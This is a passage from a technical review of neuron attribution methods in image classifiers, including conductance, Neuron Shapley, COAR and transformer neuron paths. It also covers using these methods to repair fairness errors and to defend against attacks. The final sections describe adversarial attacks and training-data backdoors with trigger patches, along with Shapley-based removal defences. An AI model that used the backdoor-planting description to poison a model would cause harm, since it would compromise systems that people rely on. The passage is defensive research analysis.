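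Conductance did well when several filters were removed together. Changing the predicted class took an average of 3.7 removals, starting with the highest-scoring filters, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Internal influence adds up the gradients along the line but ignores how much the neuron's output changes, and removing its top ten filters changed only five predictions. The paper does not report the same test for the product of gradient and activation, which would have been a stronger comparison.

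They also trained small classifiers to distinguish between five classes from the outputs of a few selected filters. With five filters chosen by conductance, accuracy averaged 69% over four sets of classes, compared with 57% for filters chosen by the product of gradient and activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%. These accuracies measure how much the filters reveal about the class, not how much the original network uses them.

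Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier and checked how closely the sum of their scores matched the effect. Conductance was no more accurate than a single gradient multiplied by the neuron's difference from its baseline output, though the researchers caution that this may not hold in networks where saturation matters more. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the baseline, rather than gradients, back through the network, had an 8% smaller error than conductance in the first convolutional layer and a 43% smaller error in the second. DeepLIFT ran in 15 seconds, compared with over nine minutes for conductance with ten steps. However, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

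### Conductance and Neuron Shapley compared

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method, Neuron Shapley, with conductance in four experiments, and it did better in all of them. In two of the experiments, they looked for harmful filters, once to raise accuracy on PPB, a set of face photographs balanced by gender and race, and once to stop attacks on Inception-v3.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance | Images used for the scores |
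|---|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reach chance accuracy | 30 | About 60 | 25,000 against 100 |
| Recall for "carousel" after 10 removals | 20% | 64% | 25 each |
| Recall for "carousel" after 20 removals | 8% | 40% | 25 each |
| Accuracy on PPB after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7%, after 105 removals | The same half of PPB |
| Filters removed for the same fall in attack success | 16 | 20 | Not stated |
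| Accuracy on unaltered images after that removal (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% | Not stated |

The reviewer called the first comparison unfair because 100 images can't include an example of each of the 1,000 classes. Ghorbani and Zou had followed the original conductance paper, which used 100 images because its implementation was slow.

The reviewer also objected to the claim that the two methods need about the same amount of computation, since conductance can be computed much faster. Ghorbani and Zou calculated it separately for each filter, which took 19 hours and about 46 million forward and backward passes. With the simplified formula, one backward pass covers all the filters, so 100 images would take 5,000 passes at their setting of 50 steps per image. All 25,000 images would take 1.25 million passes, still 37 times fewer than they used for 100, so they could easily have compared the methods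 on equal samples.

The carousel result is better evidence, because both methods used 25 images and the test used another 25. After ten removals, the network still recognised 16 of the test images with the conductance ranking and five with the Shapley ranking. After 20 removals, the counts were ten and two, respectively. Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from only one class. In the fairness comparison, which also used equal samples, the Shapley ranking achieved more with many fewer removals.

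Neuron Shapley's advantage over conductance comes partly from the final test, which fixes filters at their mean and measures performance, just as Neuron Shapley does to compute its scores. Conductance uses class scores and a black baseline, and it can't use accuracy directly because accuracy has no useful gradient. This makes Neuron Shapley the better choice for finding filters whose removal harms performance, but the comparison doesn't show that its scores describe the intact network better.

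### Fitting a linear model to damaged networks

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) remove many random sets of neurons and fit a simple formula to the results. They call the task component attribution and their method COAR. COAR produces a separate set of scores for each image.

For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, they chose a random 5% of the filters, set their weights to zero and recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They repeated this for 100,000 random sets. Then they used linear regression to find the numbers *b* and $w_i$ for which

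$$\text{margin}\;\approx\; b+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

has the smallest average squared error, where $s_i$ is 1 if filter *i* is working and 0 if it is not. The number $w_i$ is the filter's score, and the predicted effect of removing a set is the sum of its members' scores.

They tested the formula on new random sets with 5% of the filters removed. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real margins. Leave-one-out effects came second with 0.34, and the correlation for conductance was low. Squaring the correlations shows that COAR explains roughly 42% of the variation and leave-one-out effects explain 12%. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, they fitted the formula with 10% of the filters removed. The correlation was 0.74 at that level and fell only to 0.68 when they removed 15%.

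COAR has an advantage here because the test uses networks with the same amount of damage as those it was fitted to, whereas leave-one-out effects come from removing one component from an otherwise intact network. Shah and colleagues also note that the scores predict the effect of zeroing, including the unusual activations it causes.

The scores are closely related to the weighted Banzhaf value from game theory. If each filter is removed independently with a probability of 5%, the best-fitting $w_i$ equals this value, which is the filter's average marginal contribution when every other filter works with a probability of 95%. Removing exactly 5% of the filters each time should give nearly the same ranking in a large network. The next table applies this value to the recall of the zebra classifier from the earlier examples.

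| Filter | Leave-one-out effect | Fitted score with 5% missing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stripe filter | 1 | 4.5 | 35.8 |
| Hooves | 10 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| Grass | 6 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

The stripe filters still rank last, because each one's backup is missing in only 5% of the damaged networks. The linear formula also predicts that losing both would lower recall by 9 points, but the real drop is 70. Removing more filters at a time would reveal backups more often, but a network like Inception-v3 no longer works after losing a random tenth of its filters.

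COAR is slower than the gradient methods. For ResNet-50 it needs 100,000 passes per image, more than four times as many as removing each filter once. Shah and colleagues report that it still beats the other methods with a half to a fifth as many random sets, which would bring the number of passes close to that of single removals.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons from different layers as a set. The researchers first scored neurons individually in two transformers with almost identical structures. One had learned from labelled images, while the other, called MAE, had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The layers with many high-scoring neurons in one model had few in the other. They concluded that individual scores don't capture how information travels through the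 network, so they looked for a path containing one neuron from each layer.

Their neurons are the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each transformer block. To score *N* of them, they scale all their outputs together from zero to the actual values $\bar a_1,\dots,\bar a_N$ and add up the gradients of *F*, the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar a_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

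The search is greedy. It picks the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, then keeps it and tries pairing it with every neuron in the second layer, and so on to the last layer.

This joint score multiplies each neuron's output by the gradients of all the neurons in the group, so it doesn't measure how much they change the model's output, *F*. If the formula multiplied each neuron's output only by its own gradient, the total would equal the change in *F* as the neurons go from zero to full strength. Suppose neuron A outputs 10 but has no effect on *F*, while neuron B outputs 0 and *F* has a slope of 0.1 with respect to B. Zeroing both neurons doesn't change *F*, yet their joint score is (10 + 0) × (0 + 0.1) = 1. The extra products also explain how the average score in one model could reach 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

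The evidence for the method therefore comes from the removal tests. Wang and colleagues zeroed the path they had found for each image and measured the change in accuracy. They compared it with the change from zeroing the most active neuron in each layer, and with the change from zeroing the neurons selected by influence patterns, an earlier gradient-based method.

| Model | Joint score of the path | Path removed | Influence pattern removed | Most active neurons removed |
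|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 0.41 | −2.4% | −0.5% | +0.1% |
| ViT-B-32 | 0.66 | −3.8% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 1.01 | −5.3% | −1.4% | +0.2% |
| MAE-B-16 | 0.01 | −26.5% | −15.7% | −2.8% |

Removing the paths did the most damage in all four models, even though each path contains only one neuron per layer. Removing the most active neurons did little damage except in MAE, which again shows that activation is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. The joint score can't be used to compare models, however, because MAE had by far the lowest score but was damaged the most.

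Doubling the outputs of the neurons on the path raised accuracy by 2% to 7%. The search uses each image's correct label to choose the neurons, so part of this gain comes from information a classifier wouldn't have in normal use.

Requiring one neuron per layer is also debatable. Because of the skip connections, a layer may contain no important neuron, but the search will still select one. A comparison with the same number of neurons chosen freely from all layers would show whether the requirement helps.

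## Neurons responsible for one class

A filter can be essential for recognising zebras and still rank low for overall accuracy, because zebras are only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Ghorbani and Zou therefore ran Neuron Shapley on Inception-v3 again, using the recall of a single class as the performance measure V.

### Ranking filters by class recall

The search for one class has four steps:

1. Take the earlier ranking of all 17,216 filters by overall accuracy and set aside the top 20%, about 3,443 filters.
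2. Estimate Shapley values for the other 13,773 filters, with V equal to the recall of the chosen class on 25 validation images.
3. List the 100 filters with the highest values.
4. Remove filters from the top of this list, then measure recall on another 25 images of the class and accuracy over all classes.

Ghorbani and Zou set aside the top filters because they want filters that matter to the class without being crucial to the whole network. The sampler doesn't measure these top filters, but the paper doesn't say whether they also stay switched on in every coalition. If they do, the network can probably lose more of its other filters before it fails, and the scores come from a different game than the one for overall accuracy.

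The additivity axiom explains why the overall ranking misses class-specific filters. If all classes are equally common, a filter's overall score is the average of its scores for the class recalls:

$$\phi_i(V_{\text{overall}})=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c=1}^{1000}\phi_i(V_c)$$

where $V_c$ is the recall of class *c*. A filter worth 0.5 to zebras and nothing to the other 999 classes is worth only 0.0005 overall, or 0.05 percentage points. In the earlier example of a Bernstein bound, the margin of error after 3,000 orders was more than five times as large.

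Real scores are even smaller because, with early stopping, the sampler removes a given filter from a working network in only about 9% of orders. If the same holds for class recall, a filter whose removal always lowers zebra recall by 50 points gets a zebra score of about 0.044. Its score for overall accuracy is 0.000044, about the average for all the filters in Inception-v3.

### Carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells

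Ghorbani and Zou report results for four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. For each class, removing the 40 highest-ranked filters, or 0.23% of the network, sharply reduced recall for that class while overall accuracy stayed about the same. For carousels, removing just ten filters cut recall to 20%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%.

Neuron Shapley concludes that every class has a small number of critical filters, but four classes are weak evidence for a claim about 1,000. Melander and colleagues ran removal tests on ResNet-50 for all 1,000 classes, which is better evidence that such small sets are common.

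Removing filters in order of Shapley value did more damage than removing them in order of weight size, response size or leave-one-out effect. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called the alternatives rather weak, because one was a random order and two ignored what later layers do with a filter's output. The reviewer expected the comparison to include conductance for all four classes, but the paper reports it only for carousels.

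Leave-one-out effects are a stronger baseline, but using only 25 images puts them at a disadvantage. Recall on 25 images can only change in steps of 4 percentage points, and removing one filter from the intact network will usually change no predictions, so thousands of filters tie at zero. Neuron Shapley can separate these filters because it measures each one in many damaged networks, where more images are close to being misclassified. Part of its advantage may come from these extra measurements rather than from averaging over coalitions itself. Using the class score instead of recall for both methods would make the comparison fairer.

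The class-specific filters are more common in deeper layers, whereas the filters critical for overall accuracy are more common in early ones, which fits the idea that deeper layers detect more specific features. But step 1 had already set aside many of the most important early filters, and the first five layers contain only 400 filters in total, so even a random selection from the remaining filters would come mostly from deeper layers. Comparing the positions of the class-specific filters with those of all 13,773 candidates would show how much of the difference is due to which filters were available.

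For each class, Ghorbani and Zou also visualised two of the most critical filters, using Deep Dream and the five training images that activated each filter most. One zebra filter responds to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter responds to dumbbell-like shapes, and the other responds to people with visible arms. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this is because arms often appear in photographs of dumbbells, and note that earlier studies had observed the same association.

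### The arm filter and reliance on context

The arm filter suggests that the classifier recognises dumbbells partly by what usually surrounds them. Arms appear in the images that activate the filter most, and the filter ranks near the top for dumbbell recall. But neither finding shows that the filter affects dumbbell recall *because* it detects arms. It might respond to any thick bar with something round at the end, which would describe both a forearm with a fist and half a dumbbell.

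Looking at whole photographs can't settle this if they show both an arm and a dumbbell. *Granular Concept Circuits* shows more precisely which part of a picture activates the filter. It enlarges the filter's activation map to the size of the image, blurs it slightly, keeps only the strongly activated areas and crops the picture to the largest of them. If the crops for the arm filter showed elbows and no weights, the description would be more convincing.

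Removing the filter alone and testing three kinds of photographs would be stronger evidence.

| Test photographs | Expected result if the filter detects arms | Expected result if it detects part of the dumbbell |
|---|---|---|
| A person holding a dumbbell | Recall falls | Recall falls |
| A dumbbell with nobody in view | Little change or a small gain | Recall falls |
| A person holding something else | Fewer false "dumbbell" predictions | Little change |

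The small gain in the second row could come from mean removal. When no arms are in view, an arm detector's output is below its average, which may lower the score for "dumbbell". Fixing the output at its average would prevent this.

Ghorbani and Zou report no such test, and 25 test images would be too few to divide into groups. The arm filter is good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on context, but it doesn't show how often predictions depend on context. Context such as arms is useful evidence if most of the dumbbells to be classified are in somebody's hands, but it will cause errors if the classifier has to recognise dumbbells on a rack.

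### How precise a recall based on 25 images is

A recall of 8% on 25 images means the classifier recognised two of them. If those images are a random sample of carousel photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the true recall is about 2% to 25%, using the Wilson method, which is suitable for small samples. After ten removals, the classifier recognised five images, which gives an interval of about 9% to 39%.

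The collapse is not in doubt, because an intact classifier with the average recall of 74% would recognise 18 or 19 of the 25 images. The difference between 10 and 20 removals is much less certain, because it is only three images. If exactly three predictions changed and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Even a measured recall of zero would be compatible with a true recall of up to 13%.

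Ghorbani and Zou used 25 images to rank 13,773 filters, so the list may partly reflect peculiarities of those photographs, such as several carousels lit up at night. They tested on separate images, which makes the measured damage valid for the filters they removed but doesn't show that another 25 ranking images would produce a similar list. They don't report repeating the selection with different images.

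ImageNet also has about 1,200 training images per class. An experimenter could rank the filters on these, as Bau and colleagues did for their scene classifier, and keep all 50 validation images for testing. A recall of 8% would then have an interval of about 3% to 19%. But memorised training images could distort the ranking.

### What the exclusion rule builds in

The preserved overall accuracy is less informative than it seems, because Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the filters that matter most to it. Removing 20 random filters from the whole network doesn't change overall accuracy either. Removing nearly any 40 filters from outside the top 20% would probably preserve it too.

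Overall accuracy would also hide damage to other classes. If removing the 40 zebra filters reduced recall from 74% to zero in ten other classes, overall accuracy would fall by only another 0.74 percentage points.

The rule may also exclude filters that belong on the list. Suppose a filter detects hooves, and removing it lowers recall by 50 points in each of six classes of hoofed animal. Its overall score would be about 0.00026. Because the intact network's accuracy is 0.74, the lowest of the 3,443 scores in the top 20% can't exceed 0.74/3,443, or about 0.00021, unless many filters have negative scores. The hoof filter would therefore fall in the top 20%, and the rule would exclude it even though zebras and five other classes depend heavily on it.

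Chance also affects which filters the rule excludes. If the drops in overall accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the standard error after 3,000 orders is about 0.00018, almost as large as the highest possible cutoff. Many filters near the cutoff will therefore fall on the wrong side of it.

Another option is to build specificity into V. If *t* is the target class, the experimenter could use

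$$V = V_t-\lambda V_{\text{others}}$$

where $V_{\text{others}}$ is the average recall of the other classes and λ sets how heavily damage to them counts. By additivity, each filter's score is then $\phi_i(V_t)-\lambda\,\phi_i(V_{\text{others}})$. The hoof filter would lose some credit for its effect on other animals but would stay in the ranking. Ghorbani and Zou used a similar difference as V in their study of attacks.

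Both methods look for filters that matter *more* to zebras than to other classes, so they can miss filters that are necessary for recognizing zebras. An early edge detector may be as necessary as the stripe filter, but the methods will leave it out because it is also needed to recognize every other class.

### Measuring whether the damage is specific

To find out whether a set of filters is specific to one class, the experimenter should record the drop in recall for every class. For class *c*, this is

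$$d_c = V_c(N)-V_c(N\setminus R)$$

where *R* is the set of removed filters. The drops can then be averaged separately for similar classes and for the rest. To keep the choice fair, the experimenter should decide which classes count as similar before seeing the damage, for example by taking those that the intact network most often confuses with the target. The next table compares two invented removals in a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes.

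| | Removal A | Removal B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in zebra recall | 80 points | 80 points |
| Average drop in nine similar classes, such as horses and antelopes | 2 points | 30 points |
| Average drop in the other 990 classes | 0 points | 0 points |
| Drop in overall accuracy | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |
| New labels for most of the lost zebras | Horse | Many unrelated classes |

Zebra recall and overall accuracy are nearly the same after either removal, but removal A affects almost nothing except zebras, while removal B affects hoofed animals in general. In practice, removing the neurons responsible for one class is likely to damage similar classes too, since Dixit and colleagues found that digits that look alike depend on similar sets of neurons.

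The labels the network gives the lost images help explain the damage. After removal A, it still detects a horse-like animal but apparently not the stripes. After removal B, it no longer seems to identify the kind of animal. If the network gave nearly all the lost images the same unrelated label, such as "doormat", the removal might simply have raised the score for that class.

Recall should also be reported with precision, which is the share of images labelled "zebra" that show zebras. A filter that raises the zebra score for any large animal on grass will increase zebra recall, even if it also makes the network label many horses as zebras. If V is recall, the filter's Shapley value reflects the extra zebras found but not the mislabelled horses. The measure that Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts avoids this problem because it also counts images from other classes that the network wrongly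 labels as ski resorts.

This also explains why removing neurons can improve other classes. If the intact network mistakes some horses for zebras, removing the zebra filters may correct those errors. Something similar may explain the gains for country and pop in the audio study *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, where classical music and jazz shared the 26 removed neurons. In the study's emotional speech test, removing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy for both emotions and changed the others only slightly. When two classes share neurons, no selection method can make those neurons specific to one class.

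### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, measured damage in this more complete way. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without using its labels, then showed it pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and written words from a test neuroscientists use to locate specialised brain regions. They identified the units that responded more strongly to one of these categories than to the others.

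The researchers measured recognition by training a linear classifier on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. On average, the right class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 61.5% of images. They then set all the units in one group to zero and recorded how this accuracy changed for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Units removed | Classes among the worst affected |
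|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Certain places, large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

Removing the face units lowered top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 points in the ten classes most affected. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy in the same ten classes by 2.4 points. The selection of units did not guarantee this pattern, because ImageNet has no "face" class and the researchers chose the units by their responses to other pictures. They also used one set of images to identify the ten classes and another to measure the change in accuracy.

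Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from removing one group was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing another (average correlation 0.02). Removing random groups with the same number of units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between classes. Some units therefore matter much more to certain classes than to others.

Prince and colleagues could partly predict which classes would lose the most accuracy when they removed a group of units. Classes that had activated the group more strongly tended to lose more. The average correlation was −0.57, so activation accounts for about a third of the variation. This is compatible with activation's poor performance as a score for choosing which neurons to remove, because predicting which classes a given removal will damage is a different task.

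These groups are much larger than Ghorbani and Zou's sets of 40 filters. In one fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories. However, when Prince and colleagues removed only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer, the correlation between activation and damage was almost the same, at −0.54.

The losses for "seat belt" and "cradle" resemble the arm filter case. Photographs of seat belts and cradles often contain people, so the network may use a face as evidence for the object. As with dumbbells, testing the network on photographs of these objects without people would show whether this explains the losses.

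Training alone can produce such specialisation. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks developed separate processing for faces and objects, although their design reserved no part for either task. Other visual categories also separated, but to varying degrees, so finding a clear set of face units does not guarantee finding an equally clear set for carousels.

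*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested face units in Topo-Omni, a multimodal model whose units are arranged on a sheet, with face units clustered together. It reports that suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part selectively impaired face recognition. It also measured face identification after suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes and objects. This comparison matters because faces might be harder to recognise than other things, in which case damage anywhere could affect them first.

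The study also artificially pushed 15% of the face units towards "face", and the model then output "face" for nearly all images, whatever they showed. The study calls the units sufficient for face perception in the neuroscientific sense, which is tested by stimulating the units rather than by removing all the others. Forcing a unit to an unusually high output can override evidence that would normally outweigh it, so the test shows that the units *can* produce the answer "face", not how much they influence the answer in ordinary use.

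### Single classes in vision transformers and CLIP

In vision transformers, researchers have looked for class-specific attention heads as well as neurons. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) studied ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet. It selected three attention heads for each class, using a vector that represents the class in the model's last step, where the final representation is turned into class scores. Intervening on these heads quickly destroyed the model's ability to recognise that class but left its recognition of other classes largely intact.

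Three heads are about 2% of the 144 in a model of this size, a larger share than 40 filters are of Inception-v3. The selected heads are mostly in the final layers. The study's interpretation is that later layers represent more abstract concepts, but the method may also favour late heads because their outputs reach the class scores with little further processing.

Performance on the other classes also dropped somewhat. *From Concepts to Components* suggests that the losses fall on classes close to the target in the label hierarchy. That would be a milder form of the pattern in removal B of the zebra example, but confirming it would take separate results for similar and unrelated classes rather than an average over all the other classes.

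Wang and colleagues searched for a path of one neuron per layer for each image and found that the paths form clusters related to image class. This suggests that a vision transformer uses similar neurons for different photographs of the same thing. But their removal test used a separate path for each image and measured accuracy over all the images, so it doesn't show whether removing the neurons typical of one class would also lower accuracy on the others.

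A unit that responds to several unrelated things would make it harder to damage only one class. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for such units in CLIP's vision transformer. They recorded 24,576 neurons on 500 artificial pictures of coloured shapes. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features occurred: five shapes, six colours and five positions. If $a_i$ is feature *i*'s share of all these occurrences, the neuron's entropy is

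$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}a_i\ln a_i$$

Low entropy means that a few features dominate. Many of the neurons with the lowest entropy still responded to several features. One preferred circles and squares, as well as pink and red.

This measure can favour mixed neurons, which weakens the result. When every picture contains one object, a neuron that responds only to red has an entropy of 2.17, because a third of the counted features are "red" and the rest are spread over all the shapes and positions. A neuron that responds to circles and squares that are pink or red has a lower entropy, 2.10. The second neuron therefore counts as more selective although it responds to four features, so a search for the lowest entropy may miss neurons that detect just one.

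Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also found that features sharing more neurons tended to be closer together in CLIP's final representation and easier to confuse, though they describe the correlation as weak. They didn't remove any neurons. If CLIP uses the same neurons for circles and squares, removing those neurons should make it worse at recognizing both shapes and leave its recognition of triangles largely unaffected.

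## Using the scores to repair or protect a model

Ghorbani and Zou also used Neuron Shapley to look for filters that contribute to a network's failures, by changing only V. If V measures something good, such as accuracy on a group of people, the candidates for removal are the filters with negative values, which lower V on average. If V measures something bad, such as the success rate of an attack, the candidates are the filters with the highest positive values. The two searches are equivalent because reversing the sign of V reverses the sign of every Shapley value.

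Removing a filter with a negative Shapley value may not improve the model, because the filter may hurt most networks that are missing other filters but help the intact one. The experimenter still has to remove the candidate filters and measure the result.

### A face classifier that misclassified black women

Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier, SqueezeNet, correctly classified 98.0% of the test images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, but only 84.9% of PPB, the balanced set of images of black women, white women, black men and white men. Its accuracy for black women was 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

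Neuron Shapley set V to accuracy on half of PPB, removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9% and accuracy on the whole set to 91.7%, while accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. Choosing filters by conductance instead gave a smaller gain and required more removals.

If the four groups are equally large, a gain of 27.2 points for black women raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire gain on PPB. The other three groups must then have averaged about 95% before and after the repair. Accuracy on white women improved substantially, so accuracy on men probably fell. The repair may have worked partly by making the network classify more faces as female, and lowering the score required for that classification might have had the same effect without removing any filters. A comparison with this simpler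 change would show how much the choice of filters mattered.

V was also not a direct measure of fairness, because raising accuracy on white men would increase V and widen the gap between groups. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, instead measure unfairness by how much the distribution of a model's predictions differs between groups. Their measure is zero if the model gives each answer at the same rate in every group, even if it makes more errors in one group than in another.

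The sampler may not have estimated the harmful filters' values very precisely. It concentrates on filters near the 100th-highest value, so with V set to accuracy it would tend to stop measuring the most harmful filters early. Setting V to the error rate would have put these filters at the top of the ranking, where the sampler samples most.

A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked what the harmful filters respond to, but the published version doesn't explain this. Suppose one of them responds to short hair and lowers the score for "female". It may detect short hair well, and short hair may usually indicate a man among the celebrities in CelebA. Removing the filter would correct the predictions for many short-haired women in PPB, but the fault would be in how the later layers use its output and in the choice of training photographs. The repair shows that the errors depended on the removed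 filters, but not that those filters represent race or gender or that they work badly.

### Adversarial attacks on Inception-v3

In a second repair, Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that make Inception-v3 vulnerable to altered images. Their attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in 30 steps. Each step shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score of a randomly chosen class. No pixel value may differ from the original by more than 16 levels out of 255.

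Their V, attack success minus accuracy on unaltered images, takes accuracy into account because destroying the network would also stop the attack.

| Network | Attack success | Accuracy on unaltered images | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nearly 100% | 74% | About 0.26 |
| Without the 16 highest-ranked filters | 0.1% | 67% | About −0.67 |
| Destroyed (chance level) | About 0.1% | About 0.1% | About 0 |

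After the 16 removals, the attack succeeded no more often than a random choice among 1,000 classes would. The network also classified a large share of the altered images correctly again.

Two reviewers of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked whether the attack had been run again on the changed network or the test had reused images made for the original one. One wrote that reusing the old images would make the result much less surprising. Such images are tuned to one network, so many changes to that network might make them fail. A useful control would be to remove 16 other filters whose removal also lowers accuracy by 7 points and see whether the old images still work.

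Ghorbani and Zou concede that removing the filters is not an effective defence against attackers who know which ones are missing, because they can design a new attack for the changed network. They add that the success rate of attacks created on other architectures fell by 37% on average. They don't give the original rate or say whether the drop is relative. A rate of 50%, for example, would have fallen to 31.5% if the drop is relative, or to 13% if it is in percentage points.

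The paper calls these "black-box" attacks, and one reviewer still found the claim potentially misleading after reading the authors' reply. The term normally covers attackers who can't see a model's weights but can submit images and observe its predictions. Ghorbani and Zou don't appear to have tried such an attack on the changed network. Their experiment therefore shows that the original attack images depended on the 16 filters, but gives only limited evidence that removing the filters protects the model.

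Shapley values can also guide retraining instead of removal. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, set V to the change in loss when they add a small disturbance Δ*x* to an image *x*:

$$V = L(x+\Delta x)-L(x)$$

The researchers call neurons with high values "excitable" and search for altered images that activate as many of these neurons as possible. They then retrain the network on these images, which tend to expose errors. They report that this roughly tripled the network's score on CLEVER, which estimates how much an image must change before the prediction does. CLEVER doesn't depend on a particular attack, so it partly avoids the reviewers' objection to reused images.

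### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to perhaps 1% of the training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network then assigns images containing the trigger to the target class but works normally on other images.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, use Shapley values to find the neurons that make the trigger work. They assume that the defender has the network and one clean image per class, but doesn't know the trigger. Their method has four steps:

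1. For each class *c*, find a small patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class.
2. Compare the patches. If one is unusually small, its class is probably the target, because the backdoor gives the network a shortcut to that class.
3. Add this patch to the clean images, set V to the share that the network assigns to the target class, and estimate the neurons' Shapley values.
4. Remove the highest-ranked neurons, about 1% of the total, and retrain the network on the clean images.

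The search in step 1 adjusts a pattern *T* and a mask *M*, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image *a*. It minimises

$$L\big(f((1-M)\,a+M\,T),\,c\big)+\lambda\,\lVert M\rVert_1$$

where *f* is the network, *L* is low if the network predicts class *c*, and the last term penalises large patches.

Guan and colleagues estimated the values from only 50 removal orders. Their sampler ignores removals after the attack has stopped working and tends to place the neurons that look most important early in each order. It therefore measures these neurons mostly in nearly intact networks. This makes the scores biased estimates of the Shapley value, but they may predict the effect of removal better.

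To check the ranking, they compared it with one from 5,000 random orders. Of their top 50 neurons, 46 were in the top 70 of the 5,000-order ranking, compared with 27 for Ghorbani and Zou's sampler. But a test with 50 orders puts that sampler at a disadvantage. With its usual settings, the second term of the Bernstein bound is still about 14 percentage points after 50 samples, so the sampler could rule out very few neurons.

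The next table compares the method with Fine-Pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean images and then retrains the network. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then attack success.

| Attack and data | Before | Shapley removal | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 99.6% | 85.6% / 0.1% | 35.4% / 10.2% |
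| Coloured square, GTSRB | 97.0% / 99.6% | 96.9% / 0.5% | 96.3% / 6.2% |
| Pair of glasses, faces | 98.4% / 100% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.7% / 0.1% |
| Image warping, GTSRB | 98.2% / 98.1% | 97.5% / 0.9% | 37.9% / 10.8% |

Guan and colleagues ran ten tests, and attack success fell below 1% in every one. In seven of them, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point or rose slightly. Fine-Pruning removed about a quarter of the neurons and then had very few images for retraining, only ten for CIFAR-10. Fine-Pruning did better with more data, so the table mainly shows that Shapley removal works when clean images are scarce.

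The reconstructed patches differed from the real triggers in shape and colour, but ranking the neurons with the real triggers instead changed the results little. The selected neurons were therefore not specific to the reconstructed patches. This is stronger evidence than the Inception-v3 experiment provides, because that experiment used the same kind of attack for both ranking and testing.

A defender without clean images can reconstruct substitutes from the averages and variances stored in the batch normalisation layers. Using the Shapley ranking with these substitutes reduced accuracy more, so Guan and colleagues combined two rankings and chose neurons with high values for attack success and low values for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 100% to 0.9% and accuracy from 86.5% to 83.0%.

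*Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) also removes neurons in order of Shapley value, which it estimates from about 40 removal sequences. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes another measure for choosing neurons, the difference between a neuron's activations on clean and triggered images. This difference shows which neurons respond to the trigger, while a Shapley value for attack success shows which ones the attack depends on.

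Adjusting a model's weights may repair it better than removing neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) aims to narrow a performance gap between pruning and fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training. Sun and colleagues find suspicious neurons with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, then search for better weights for those neurons. For backdoors, they report a repair score up to 10.56% higher than the best competing method's, with accuracy usually falling by less than 2%. But their backdoor procedure compares the faulty model with a clean one, which someone who has downloaded a suspicious model may not have.

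Removing neurons works well against a backdoor only if the model's normal task doesn't depend on the neurons the backdoor uses. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Removing the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by 4 points had no consistent effect on the attack. The paper's explanation is that the backdoor used neurons that the normal task also used. A Shapley ranking might find such neurons, but removing them would still damage normal performance.

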